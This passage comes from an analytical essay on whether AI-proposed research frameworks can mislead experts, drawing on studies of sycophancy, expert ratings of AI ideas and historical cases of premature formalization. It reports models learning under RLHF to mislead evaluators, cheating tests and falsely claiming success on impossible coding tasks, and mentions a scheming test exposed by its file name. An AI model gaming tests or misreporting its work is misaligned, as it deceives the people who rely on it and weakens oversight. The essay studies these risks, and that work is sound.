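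Some of a model's errors may also escape notice because no human would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it learns what the test is for, and the result is worthless. An experienced reviewer checks for the mistakes that colleagues make, and few colleagues would reveal a test's purpose in its file name. Language models can also sometimes recognize who wrote a text from clues too slight for people to notice, so the tested model might recognize the test's author even if the file name reveals nothing.

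Unfamiliar errors can be easy to see, as the unreadable solution in *First Proof Second Batch* shows, and they may stand out because they are odd. But reviewers reject the odd errors they notice, and training on those rejections leaves the model with the ones they miss.

### A disputed experiment on misled evaluators

Wen and colleagues tried to observe this process directly. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and asked people to judge the results before and after RLHF. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

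After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, but the work was correct barely more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the question task and from 47% to 70% in another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests the evaluators had time to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

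*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard citation for the claim that approval training teaches models to mislead, but its findings are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs, which they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. In their forum post on the critique, they call their evidence "not comprehensive" and note that feedback from paid annotators differs from feedback from ordinary users. According to a reader's comment under the post, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic.

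The 2024 figures therefore do not measure how strongly ordinary approval training teaches models to mislead. Later work on false theorems and unjustified premises has shown that convincing wrong answers are common in mathematics, even from much stronger models, but it has not isolated RLHF as the cause. The argument from incentives still stands, since a reward based on approval favours errors that look correct, but nobody has reliably measured the size of the effect.

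### Choosing the most appealing of a hundred proposals

Researchers can end up with a bad framework even if the model has no bias towards pleasing them, because they choose the one they like best. Suppose a model proposes 100 frameworks and a team adopts the most appealing. Each framework's merit, M, is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The team cannot observe merit, only appeal, A = M + E, where E is an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

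Appeal then has a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²). The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected appeal is 2.51 × √(1 + σ²). Merit accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of the variance in appeal, and the winner's expected merit is that fraction of its expected appeal.

| Standard deviation of the error, σ | Winner's expected appeal | Winner's expected merit |
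|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

With σ = 3, nine tenths of the chosen framework's appeal is error. The framework is still better than the average proposal, but a team that takes its appeal at face value will be far too confident in it. Asking for more proposals, which is easy with a language model, widens the gap between appeal and merit. If the team picks from 10,000 proposals, the winner's expected appeal rises to 12.2, but its expected merit rises only to 1.2.

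If nine reviewers each rate a proposal with an error of standard deviation 3, averaging their ratings reduces the standard deviation to 1 if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 3 if they all share the same error. Sycophancy makes shared errors more likely, because a proposal shaped to fit a team's existing views will appeal to everyone who holds them.

The calculation also treats merit as a single number, although a framework may be good for one purpose and bad for another. It assumes the proposals are independent, although 100 proposals from one model may share a fault and so offer less choice than 100 independent ones. Finally, it measures merit relative to the average proposal, so if the average proposal is worthless, one that is 0.8 standard deviations better may be worthless too.

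The assumption of normal errors matters most, because it makes very large errors extremely rare. Heavy-tailed errors have extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does. As a crude example, suppose σ = 1 again, but each framework has a 1% chance of hitting a blind spot that adds 10 to its appeal regardless of merit. The chance that at least one of the 100 proposals hits the blind spot is 63%, and a proposal that hits it will almost always win. The winner's expected merit falls from 1.8 to about 0.8. A team that considered only ten proposals would do slightly better, at about 1.0, because probably none of them would hit the blind spot.

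The outcome is worse if the errors have truly heavy tails. If they follow a power law while merit remains normal, the winner's expected merit falls back towards zero as the number of proposals grows. Extreme appeal is then almost no evidence of merit, because a huge error is much more likely to have caused it than huge merit.

Petrov and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with a model as the judge. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four responses to each false theorem and then picked a winner in a knockout tournament. This lowered its rate of false proofs from 56% to about 50%. A perfect judge choosing from the same responses would have lowered it to about 43%, so the model's preference for sycophantic answers eliminated more than half of the possible reduction.

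### Tasks that cannot be done

A request for a framework may have no good answer yet, and models often behave worst when they cannot do what the user asks. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from system cards, where developers publish test results for new models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. The two figures measure different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest. Both cards date from April 2026, and their results may not apply to later models.

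Coding results are indirect evidence about frameworks. A programmer who doubts that a task is finished can run the program, and the developers could count the false claims only because they knew that the tasks were impossible. A researcher who asks for a theory of deception in AI systems doesn't know whether a good one is possible yet. If it isn't, the honest answer is that the model doesn't have one, but a model that behaves as these did on the impossible coding tasks would offer something that looks like a theory.

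### Would better models make fewer such errors?

A natural objection is that these faults come from immature technology and might disappear without anyone doing much about them if models keep improving. In *BrokenMath*, models that solved more of the original problems tended to accept fewer false ones, with a correlation of −0.62. In *Ask Don't Tell*, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o.

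Greater capability should remove errors caused by ignorance or carelessness, such as a misremembered theorem, an invalid step or a relevant paper the model didn't connect to the problem. GPT-5 missed older work that cast doubt on the formalism behind its equation for Hsu, and a stronger model might well have found the connection. Such errors also lower a model's reward during training when the task has a checkable answer.

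The selection calculation partly supports the objection. Suppose that a better model doubles the standard deviation of merit from 1 to 2, while the standard deviation of the team's error stays at 3. The most appealing of 100 proposals then has an expected merit of 2.8, up from 0.8. A more persuasive model may well increase the error, but the error's standard deviation would have to grow to about 12.5 to cancel that gain. Even if it stays at 3, the team would still overrate its choice by about 6 points, which matters if the team is deciding whether an AI system is safe to release.

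Greater capability protects a model less against errors that its training rewards. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that, on questions without correct answers, Google's PaLM models became more sycophantic as they grew larger, and again after instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask. Those models are old, but in more recent results, too, a model's ability does not reliably predict how sycophantic it is. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer almost the same share of research questions in *Beyond Benchmarks*, yet GPT-5.4 avoids false proofs more than twice as often. DeepSeek V3.1 was among the better problem-solvers in *BrokenMath* but accepted more false theorems than any other model tested.

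GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 by 7 points on the research questions and by 34 points on the false claims. Such a large improvement on the false claims, with only a modest gain in ability, suggests that OpenAI changed something in the training, although *Beyond Benchmarks* does not identify the cause. AISI likewise suggests that newer models may be less sycophantic because their developers trained them against sycophancy. In mathematics, developers can do this by altering true theorems to make them false and rewarding models that object. To do the same for frameworks in an unsettled field, they would need a set of frameworks that the field already knows to be misleading.

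## Can experts tell a good AI-proposed idea from a bad one before it is tried?

Nobody has assembled a set of misleading frameworks to test expert judgement with. The closest evidence comes from smaller research proposals, which experts rated before other researchers tried them. In the main experiment, experts preferred AI-written ideas to human ones when they read the proposals, but the preference disappeared once researchers had carried the ideas out. The AI-written ideas came from a 2024 language model, and nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment with a newer one.

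### Rating the ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from humans and AI. The study paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one project proposal each. All the proposals were about prompting, which means wording and sequencing the instructions given to a language model, and each addressed one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or social bias. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them by repeatedly predicting which of two proposals a conference would accept. A third group of proposals came from the agent's ideas that Si himself judged best.

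A language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the AI ideas from the human ones. The 79 expert reviewers, who did not know where each idea came from, gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. This difference was significant under all three of the study's statistical tests. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement (5.19 against 4.55), which was significant under two of the tests. They scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher for expected effectiveness and overall quality, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

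The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The reviewers also agreed only slightly more often than chance. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same measure gives 72% for papers submitted to a major AI conference, which, unlike the ideas, contain results. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but almost not at all with feasibility (0.10).

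### Carrying the ideas out

The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), had 43 researchers carry out the ideas. Each named the topics they knew and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. They had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change the details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each wrote a four-page paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers blind.

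| Measure (1–10) | Human ideas, before and after | Change | AI ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures. The clearest case is effectiveness, which was forecast in the first study and judged from actual results in the second. On average, reviewers' forecasts were almost exactly right for the human ideas but nearly two points too high for the AI ideas.

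The study by Si and colleagues gives good evidence that experts overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that those ideas were worse than the human ones. After execution, the AI ideas scored lower on every measure, but none of the differences was significant when the researchers gave each idea a single average score. When they counted every review separately, the AI ideas were significantly worse for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality. The first analysis is safer because several reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence.

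### Why the AI ideas fell further

One possible explanation is that the researchers did a worse job on the AI ideas. Reviewers found the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original proposals (6.42 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ones) and gave their code the same average score. In both groups, the researchers made about three changes per project, all to details of the experiments, such as the dataset or the language model tested. However, they spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ones, and the study doesn't establish why.

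In six projects, all based on AI ideas, researchers replaced the proposed human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. One of these proposals had promised ratings by native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer in the first study had singled out as a possible major contribution. After the change, another reviewer criticized the paper for having no human evaluation. But when Si and colleagues removed all six ideas from the analysis, the scores of the remaining AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

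The reviewers also had more to judge in the second study. Before execution, many had assumed that the method would work. "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper," one wrote about an AI idea for reducing bias. After execution, reviewers could see weak results, missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One AI method was hardly better than a basic prompt for empathy. This closer review could lower scores, but the human ideas went through it too and kept their scores on three of the four measures.

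Two further explanations, which Si and colleagues did not test, could account for part of the gap. First, the agent had chosen its proposals from a large pool by how likely a conference seemed to accept them, which inflates appeal more than merit. Second, chance may have raised the first scores of the AI ideas that researchers carried out and lowered those of the human ideas, and such scores tend to move back toward the average when measured again. The AI ideas carried out had an average forecast of 6.00 for effectiveness, compared with 5.48 and 5.57 for the first study's two groups of AI ideas. The human ideas carried out had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. The AI ideas' effectiveness scores later fell 1.83 points more than the human ideas' scores did. If both deviations were entirely luck, they would account for about 0.75 of those points, leaving more than a point. The same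 correction hardly changes the result for novelty.

### Did the ratings predict which ideas would work?

Experts could overrate AI ideas as a group and still pick out the better ones. An appendix to the execution study compares each idea's ratings before and after execution. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 among AI ideas and 0.21 among human ideas, so the AI ideas that reviewers found more exciting before execution tended to get lower excitement ratings afterward.

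None of these figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. With 24 ideas, a correlation must be above about 0.40 or below about -0.40 to be significant, and a study would need about 85 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. Noise in the ratings also weakens the observed correlations. If real differences between ideas accounted for 30% of the variation in the first ratings and 60% in the second, and the underlying qualities correlated at 0.6, the observed correlation would be about 0.6 × √(0.3 × 0.6), or 0.25. The experts may therefore have had some insight that a study this small could not detect. But a team choosing between proposals has only the noisy ratings, which were of little help here.

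A trained system might forecast better than reviewers do. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested one on 33 unpublished ideas about prompting that experts had carried out, some proposed by people and some by an AI. The system correctly predicted whether an idea would beat an existing method in 21 cases, or 64%. This result is hopeful but not firm, because someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

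### What newer models change

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and later models may propose better ideas. No study seems to have repeated the full experiment with a 2026 model writing the ideas, experts rating them, and researchers carrying them out. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closest to repeating the first two steps, with six models. In blind review, AI proposals scored lower than research papers from 2026 on every measure of quality. The gap was 20 points for expected success but only 4 for presentation.

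That result is more reassuring than the 2024 one, since these reviewers were not won over by good presentation. But the AI faced a much harder comparison, because the 2026 papers came out of finished projects, whereas the human ideas in the first study by Si and colleagues were mostly a few days old. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-generated, so they may have marked the proposals down because they recognized the source. Expected success is also only a forecast, which may be too high or too low.

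A judge can also prefer an untested idea to one that has been carried out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 pairs of proposals in a blind study. One proposal in each pair was the version the researchers had carried out, and the other was an untested rewrite. A judge given only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten of the pairs, and letting the judge look up related literature did not prevent this. The rewrites might have worked, but the text could not show whether they would.

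When ideas are easy to test, researchers can try many instead of judging them in advance. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas, then wrote and ran the code to test them. Each model's best idea could beat the existing solution. Because the best ideas were identified by measured results, it didn't matter which ones looked best beforehand. This approach only works when everyone accepts the measure, and a new framework usually comes with its own way of measuring success.

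### Theories checked against later papers

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Theorizer, a system that generates theories about AI research. Theories are closer to frameworks than prompting methods are. Given a question, Theorizer finds up to 100 relevant papers, extracts their results, and has a language model write theories to account for them. Each theory consists of one or more laws, such as "X increases Y", with the conditions under which the law should hold and the evidence for it. GPT-4.1 wrote 2,856 theories in answer to 100 questions, some from the retrieved papers and some from memory alone. Its instructions asked for either accuracy or novelty.

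Jansen and colleagues then backtested the theories by scoring them against results published after the papers used to build them. The system built the theories from papers published up to June 2025, and the test used 4,554 papers from the following six months. For each law, a language model wrote roughly five predictions and specified in advance what experiment would test each one and what result would contradict it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified each later paper as supporting a prediction, contradicting it or having no bearing on it.

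| Theories written for | Source | Relevant evidence that supported the predictions | Laws tested by at least one later paper | GPT-4.1's estimate that a law was true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory | 88% | 45% | 79% |
| Accuracy | Papers | 90% | 51% | 83% |
| Novelty | Memory | 34% | 4% | 67% |
| Novelty | Papers | 61% | 16% | 76% |

GPT-4.1 slightly underestimated how likely the theories it wrote for accuracy were to be true, and greatly overestimated this for those it wrote for novelty. With no papers to consult, it gave its novel laws a 67% chance of being true, but only 34% of the relevant evidence supported them. That figure is based on only 34 laws, the ones researchers happened to have tested. The 90% figure for the laws written for accuracy may be too high, because researchers publish successes more readily than failures, so a prediction that some method helps will find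 more support than it deserves. But this bias should favour the novel laws too, so it probably does not explain why they did so much worse.

Most of the novel predictions were never tested. Even when GPT-4.1 had papers to work from, the later literature contained evidence on only 6% of its novelty-focused predictions, compared with 24% of its accuracy-focused ones. Half a year is a short time, and some of those predictions may still prove correct. But a researcher who liked one of the novel theories would probably have found no published result against it in that time.

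The backtest also gives some evidence that a judge can tell good theories from bad ones in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rated the laws for plausibility on a 10-point scale before the backtest. The accuracy-focused laws scored 7.9 with papers and 7.1 from memory, and the novelty-focused laws scored 6.3 and 5.0, which is the same order as in the backtest. However, averages over four groups don't show whether the judge could pick out the bad laws within a group. The same model also judged the later evidence, so it may have made the same mistakes twice. The less reliable novelty-focused laws scored higher for specificity, at about 8 against 5.3 and 6.5 for the accuracy-focused laws, so the precision that makes claims look scientific was not a sign of reliability here.

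### Two unpublished questions

In the studies by Si and colleagues, people carried out the AI's ideas. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents do the whole project. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two papers that were not yet public, then asked original authors to grade the result as a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and additional computing credit.

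The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The researchers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. They objected that the datasets were small, artificial or hand-picked, that the conclusions went beyond the evidence, that little was new, and that the writing hid what the agent had done.

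Both authors had nevertheless found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first attempts. The agents went wrong later, when they dropped those hypotheses after small, weak tests and did not return to them. In the project on tables, the agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example. If other researchers had accepted the claim, they might have stopped looking for such a detector, which is the sort of harm a misleading framework does. Nguyen was well placed to reject it after spending months on the same question.

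These two cases are partly evidence against the worry, because the bad research did not appeal to the experts who read it. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers more attractive. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, though it usually gave a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. A more lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

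Two cases tell us very little about how often agents fail, since an agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row one time in four. The graders were co-authors of the study by Kirgis and colleagues, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the questions in their own way. The team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A rerun of the question on tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in similar ways, which makes a fault in the original set-up a less likely explanation. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports a similar pattern, in which three of four attempts to automate a whole project failed during implementation or evaluation. In all these cases the agents carried out their own ideas, so it is hard to tell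 whether an idea was bad or the agent handled it badly.

### From research ideas to frameworks

The execution study is the best evidence that an AI-written idea can look better than it turns out to be. It covers 24 AI ideas from one model in one branch of computer science, so it cannot show how often AI-proposed frameworks mislead people. Those ideas were also much easier to check than a framework would be. A prompting method that doesn't work produces poor scores after about a hundred hours of effort, and the mistake takes up a few weeks of one researcher's time. A framework may itself supply the measures that researchers would use to judge it. The second study tested the provisional judgements of reviewers who had assumed that the experiments would succeed, but there may be no such test for a framework in an unsettled field.

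Language models may also offer framework-like ideas more readily than people do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) classified research ideas by the kind of contribution they made. Explicit synthesis or unification, meaning the combination of existing approaches into one, made up 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas. Many of these were probably modest combinations of two methods. But an idea that unifies a field's scattered results is attractive for the same reason a framework is. It gives a sense of order, and it can do so even if the unified concept doesn't match anything real.

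Expert ratings that reliably predicted outcomes would be strong evidence against the worry. A convincing test would need at least a hundred AI-written ideas from current models, several independent raters for each, and people to carry out the weak ideas as well as the promising ones. If the ideas experts rated highly did clearly better, with a correlation of 0.5 or more between ratings and outcomes, expert judgement would be a useful filter, at least where outcomes exist. Some signs already point that way, such as the accurate average forecasts for human ideas and the low expectations of the reviewers in *IdeaTaste*. A correlation near zero in a study of that size would be more troubling than anything reported so far, because the experts would be judging ordinary projects in their own field, which should be easier than judging a new set of concepts.

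## How does this compare with theories that scientists formalized too early?

The studies of expert judgement followed research ideas for a few months, too short a time to see a field adopt a framework and give it up, but historians have traced theories over decades. The closest parallels to a misleading AI proposal are cases of premature formalization, in which scientists gave a theory exact mathematical form before anyone knew whether its concepts fitted the subject. We can learn from these cases what attracted people to the theories and why they eventually abandoned them, but not how often early formalization goes wrong, because the cases are famous partly for their failure.

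### Atoms as rings of fluid

In January 1867 the Edinburgh physicist Peter Guthrie Tait showed William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, an apparatus that produced smoke rings. The rings reminded Kelvin of a proof that Hermann von Helmholtz had published nine years earlier. It showed that in a frictionless fluid, a tube of spinning fluid must close into a ring or end at the fluid's boundary. Nothing can create or destroy such a ring, and its strength, the product of its cross-section and its rate of spin, never changes. A month later Kelvin announced that atoms might be such rings in a frictionless fluid that fills all space.

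The idea had several attractions. Most chemists pictured atoms as infinitely hard lumps and explained the properties of matter by attributing them to the lumps, whereas the permanence of Kelvin's atoms followed from a theorem. His atoms could also vibrate, which suggested why each element gives off light of particular colours. Sodium emits two yellow colours very close together, so Kelvin thought its atom might be two similar rings linked like a chain. Rings can also form knots, and *Kelvin's Vortex Theory of the Atom* records that he told the Royal Society of Edinburgh their infinite variety was "more than sufficient" to explain all known matter. James Clerk Maxwell admired the theory because, once the fluid is moving, the laws of motion determine everything an atom does, and nobody can add a new force to rescue a failed prediction.

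In *The Vortex Atom* (2002), Helge Kragh dates the vortex atom theory from 1867 to about 1898. More than a dozen British mathematicians and physicists worked on it or on the mathematics around it. Most of them had trained at Cambridge, where the curriculum prepared them for this sort of problem. Hardly anyone outside Britain and the United States took it up, and Helmholtz himself ignored it. The theory also appealed to religious scientists, since it implied that only a creator could have set the vortex rings spinning.

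The mathematics developed considerably, but the theory had little connection to experiment. J. J. Thomson, who later discovered the electron, won a Cambridge prize at 25 for an essay on how two rings affect each other. William Hicks worked out how hollow rings behave, and Micaiah Hill did the same for spherical vortices. When critics complained of slow progress, supporters blamed the difficulty of the calculations. Tait thought that a full analysis of one collision between two rings might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for two or three generations. In 1895 Hicks used this difficulty to defend the theory, arguing that nobody could test it until the mathematics had advanced.

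Maxwell had been glad that the vortex theory left no room for adjustment, but by then it could again be adjusted to fit the evidence. In 1896 the Dublin physicist George Francis FitzGerald calculated that if atoms are thin rings, a mercury atom must have about 2,800 times the volume of a hydrogen atom, which disagreed with experiment. He kept the theory and suggested that the rings might be thick, or that atoms might be spherical or worm-shaped vortices. Kragh points out that the theory could have accommodated any other atomic weight just as easily, so it "explained too much – and therefore too little".

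No experiment refuted the vortex atom. Kelvin gave it up around 1887, after concluding that the rings were unstable and failing to derive magnetism or gravity from them. J. J. Thomson had quietly dropped it by about 1890. Kragh calls this "abandonment by exhaustion". Even so, the American physicist Albert Michelson wrote in 1903 that the theory ought to be true even if it was not.

Some of the work on vortex atoms remained useful after the theory was abandoned. Tait wanted to match knots to chemical elements, and he wondered why there were so many more knots than elements. He spent about ten years tabulating knots, and his tables helped found knot theory, now a large branch of mathematics. J. J. Thomson reused his stability calculations for vortex rings in his 1904 model of an atom made of electrons.

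### Did the aether lack supporting evidence?

Many physicists took Kelvin's fluid to be the luminiferous aether, which Bowkis and colleagues cite as an idea that lacked supporting evidence. But the history suggests that demanding evidence may not be enough.

A good deal of evidence supported the aether. Interference and diffraction showed that light behaves as a wave, so physicists expected it to travel through a medium. The aether theory also made a numerical prediction that came true. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel proposed that a moving transparent substance drags light along at a fraction 1 − 1/n² of the substance's speed, where n is its refractive index. For water the fraction is about 0.44. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau sent light with and against a stream of water and measured how far the pattern of bright and dark bands moved. He measured a shift of 0.23 of a band, close to the 0.20 that Fresnel's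 formula predicted and well below the 0.46 that full dragging would have given.

Special relativity's rule for adding speeds gives the same fraction without an aether. Fizeau's experiment had therefore supported an equation that both theories share, but physicists had credited the equation's success to the aether. Kragh describes the aether as firmly established in British physics by the 1870s, with only a few dissenters.

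Michelson and Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the aether in 1887 and found no sign of it, but that didn't end belief in the aether either. FitzGerald and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz each responded that objects might shrink along their direction of motion by just enough to hide the effect. Most physicists lost interest in the aether after Einstein, but J. J. Thomson was still calling it "the working system of the universe" in 1937. A researcher who asks for supporting evidence before adopting an AI's framework may well get some, and that evidence may be as sound as Fizeau's even if the framework is wrong.

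### Equations for learning

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, wanted a science of behaviour modelled on Newton's *Principia*, with postulates, theorems and exact predictions. In 1940 he and several colleagues published a theory of how people memorize lists of nonsense syllables, written partly in symbolic logic. His *Principles of Behavior* (1943) offered laws for the behaviour of mammals in general, including people, although much of the data came from rats.

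Hull's central quantity was habit strength, H, the strength of the link between a situation and a response. Each reward closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the habit's present strength and its maximum, M. After N rewards, this gives

H = M(1 − e<sup>−kN</sup>),

where k sets the speed of learning. If each reward closes a tenth of the gap, the habit reaches 65% of its maximum after ten rewards and 90% after 22. Multiplying H by drive, D, which depends on such things as hours without food, gives the tendency to respond. Hull then subtracted terms for fatigue, added random variation and supposed that the animal responds when the total exceeds a threshold. He even invented units, measuring habits in "habs" and the tendency to respond in "wats", after the behaviourist John B. Watson.

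Hull's theory gave graduate students plenty to do, because every curve needed measuring and every constant needed estimating. The results were then used to correct the theory. By one count, about 40% of the experimental papers in two leading American journals between 1941 and 1950 referred to Hull's work, as did about 70% of those on learning and motivation.

Experiments could also contradict the theory, and Hull revised it when they did. In 1942 Leo Crespi reported that rats ran faster or slower almost at once when he changed the size of their reward. In Hull's 1943 equations, reward size affected the habit itself, which should change only gradually. In his last version of the theory, he made reward size a separate factor that multiplies H and D. This was a reasonable repair, but it left open whether "habit strength" was a real quantity or just a symbol that made the curves fit.

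The American psychologist Sigmund Koch pressed that question in a book-length critique, published in 1954 in the collection *Modern Learning Theory*. He found that Hull had tied his symbols only loosely to things an experimenter can observe, and that many of his derivations of theorems from the postulates were incomplete. Hull had drawn his curves for habit and drive largely from two experiments that measured how long rats kept pressing a bar after the food stopped. Nothing guaranteed that the same curves would hold for a different response or another species, let alone for humans.

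Hull had died in 1952. His colleague Kenneth Spence kept a modified version of the theory going into the 1960s, but others moved to smaller mathematical models of single experiments, and then to theories of memory and attention that did not use habs. The rule that learning closes a fraction of a gap survived in Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 model, which measured the gap from the combined prediction of all the signals present. Their model explains why a rat that already expects a shock after a tone learns little about a light that appears with the tone, since the tone's prediction leaves no gap to close.

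### A theorem about sudden change

Catastrophe theory began with sound mathematics. The French mathematician René Thom studied systems that settle at the lowest point of a smooth landscape, as a ball settles in a valley. When outside factors slowly change the landscape, the valley may disappear and the ball may suddenly roll into another. Thom's theorem states that with at most four such factors, these sudden changes typically take one of only seven basic shapes.

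The cusp, the shape that people applied most often, has two factors, a and b. The system rests at values of x where x³ − bx − a = 0. If b is zero or negative, x changes smoothly as a changes. If b = 3, x rises gradually to −1 as a slowly increases, then jumps to 2 when a passes 2. When a falls again, x stays high until a reaches −2, then jumps back down. The cusp thus accounts for both a sudden change and a delay in reversing it.

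Christopher Zeeman, a mathematician at Warwick, gave the theory its name and used cusps to describe things as varied as stock market crashes, prison riots and dogs torn between rage and fear. In a model of public opinion that he built with Carlos Isnard, x is the level of military action a country favours, a is the threat it faces and b is the cost of war. When war is expensive, opinion divides into hawks and doves, and a slowly growing threat produces a sudden declaration of war. Zeeman's 1976 article in *Scientific American* brought the theory to a wide public, and some press reports compared it with the invention of calculus.

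Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked the applications of catastrophe theory in *Nature* in October 1977, and Zahler (1978) continued the exchange there in *Catastrophe theory reply*. Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, treated the war model as typical. They argued that its catastrophes only restate the fact that discontinuities exist. On this view, the model teaches nothing to someone who already knows that wars can start suddenly.

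The theorem applies only to systems that settle at the low points of some landscape, and nobody had shown that public opinion does. It also describes shapes only up to a smooth stretching of the variables, so it does not determine the level of threat at which the jump will occur. The mathematics was correct, and wars do start suddenly, but the theorem gave no reason to connect the two. This case resembles a persuasive AI proposal more closely than the vortex atom does, because the reader can check the theorem, find it true and assume that the application is correct too.

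The boom in catastrophe theory lasted only about five years. Thom's mathematics still underlies the study of singularities, and the theory works well where the landscape it assumes is real, as with the stability of ships or the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. Some economists have since argued that the reaction against its overselling went too far and discouraged useful models of abrupt change.

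### The definitions of 1936

In the 1930s, logicians wanted to know whether a mechanical method could determine if any given statement in a standard system of logic is provable. They could recognize such a method without a general definition of "method", but to prove that none existed, they had to define exactly what counted as one. No experiment could show whether a definition was right, and no proof could either, because the definition had to match an informal idea.

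Several people proposed definitions of what can be calculated, and the definitions looked very different. Alonzo Church, at Princeton, used a notation in which calculation consists of substituting one expression into another. Kurt Gödel, building on a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, used systems of equations. Alan Turing, in Cambridge, analysed what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper, and reduced it to a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Emil Post, in New York, described a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks or erases them. In 1936 Church's student Stephen Kleene published a proof that Church's and Gödel's definitions cover the same functions. Turing proved the same for his machines and Church's notation in an appendix to his own paper. Every serious definition proposed since then has also covered the same functions.

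The agreement among the four definitions was evidence because they could easily have disagreed. An earlier, narrower class, the primitive recursive functions, had looked promising until 1928, when Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside it that anyone can compute by following rules. If the four definitions had mainly reflected their inventors' tastes, they would probably have described four different classes of functions.

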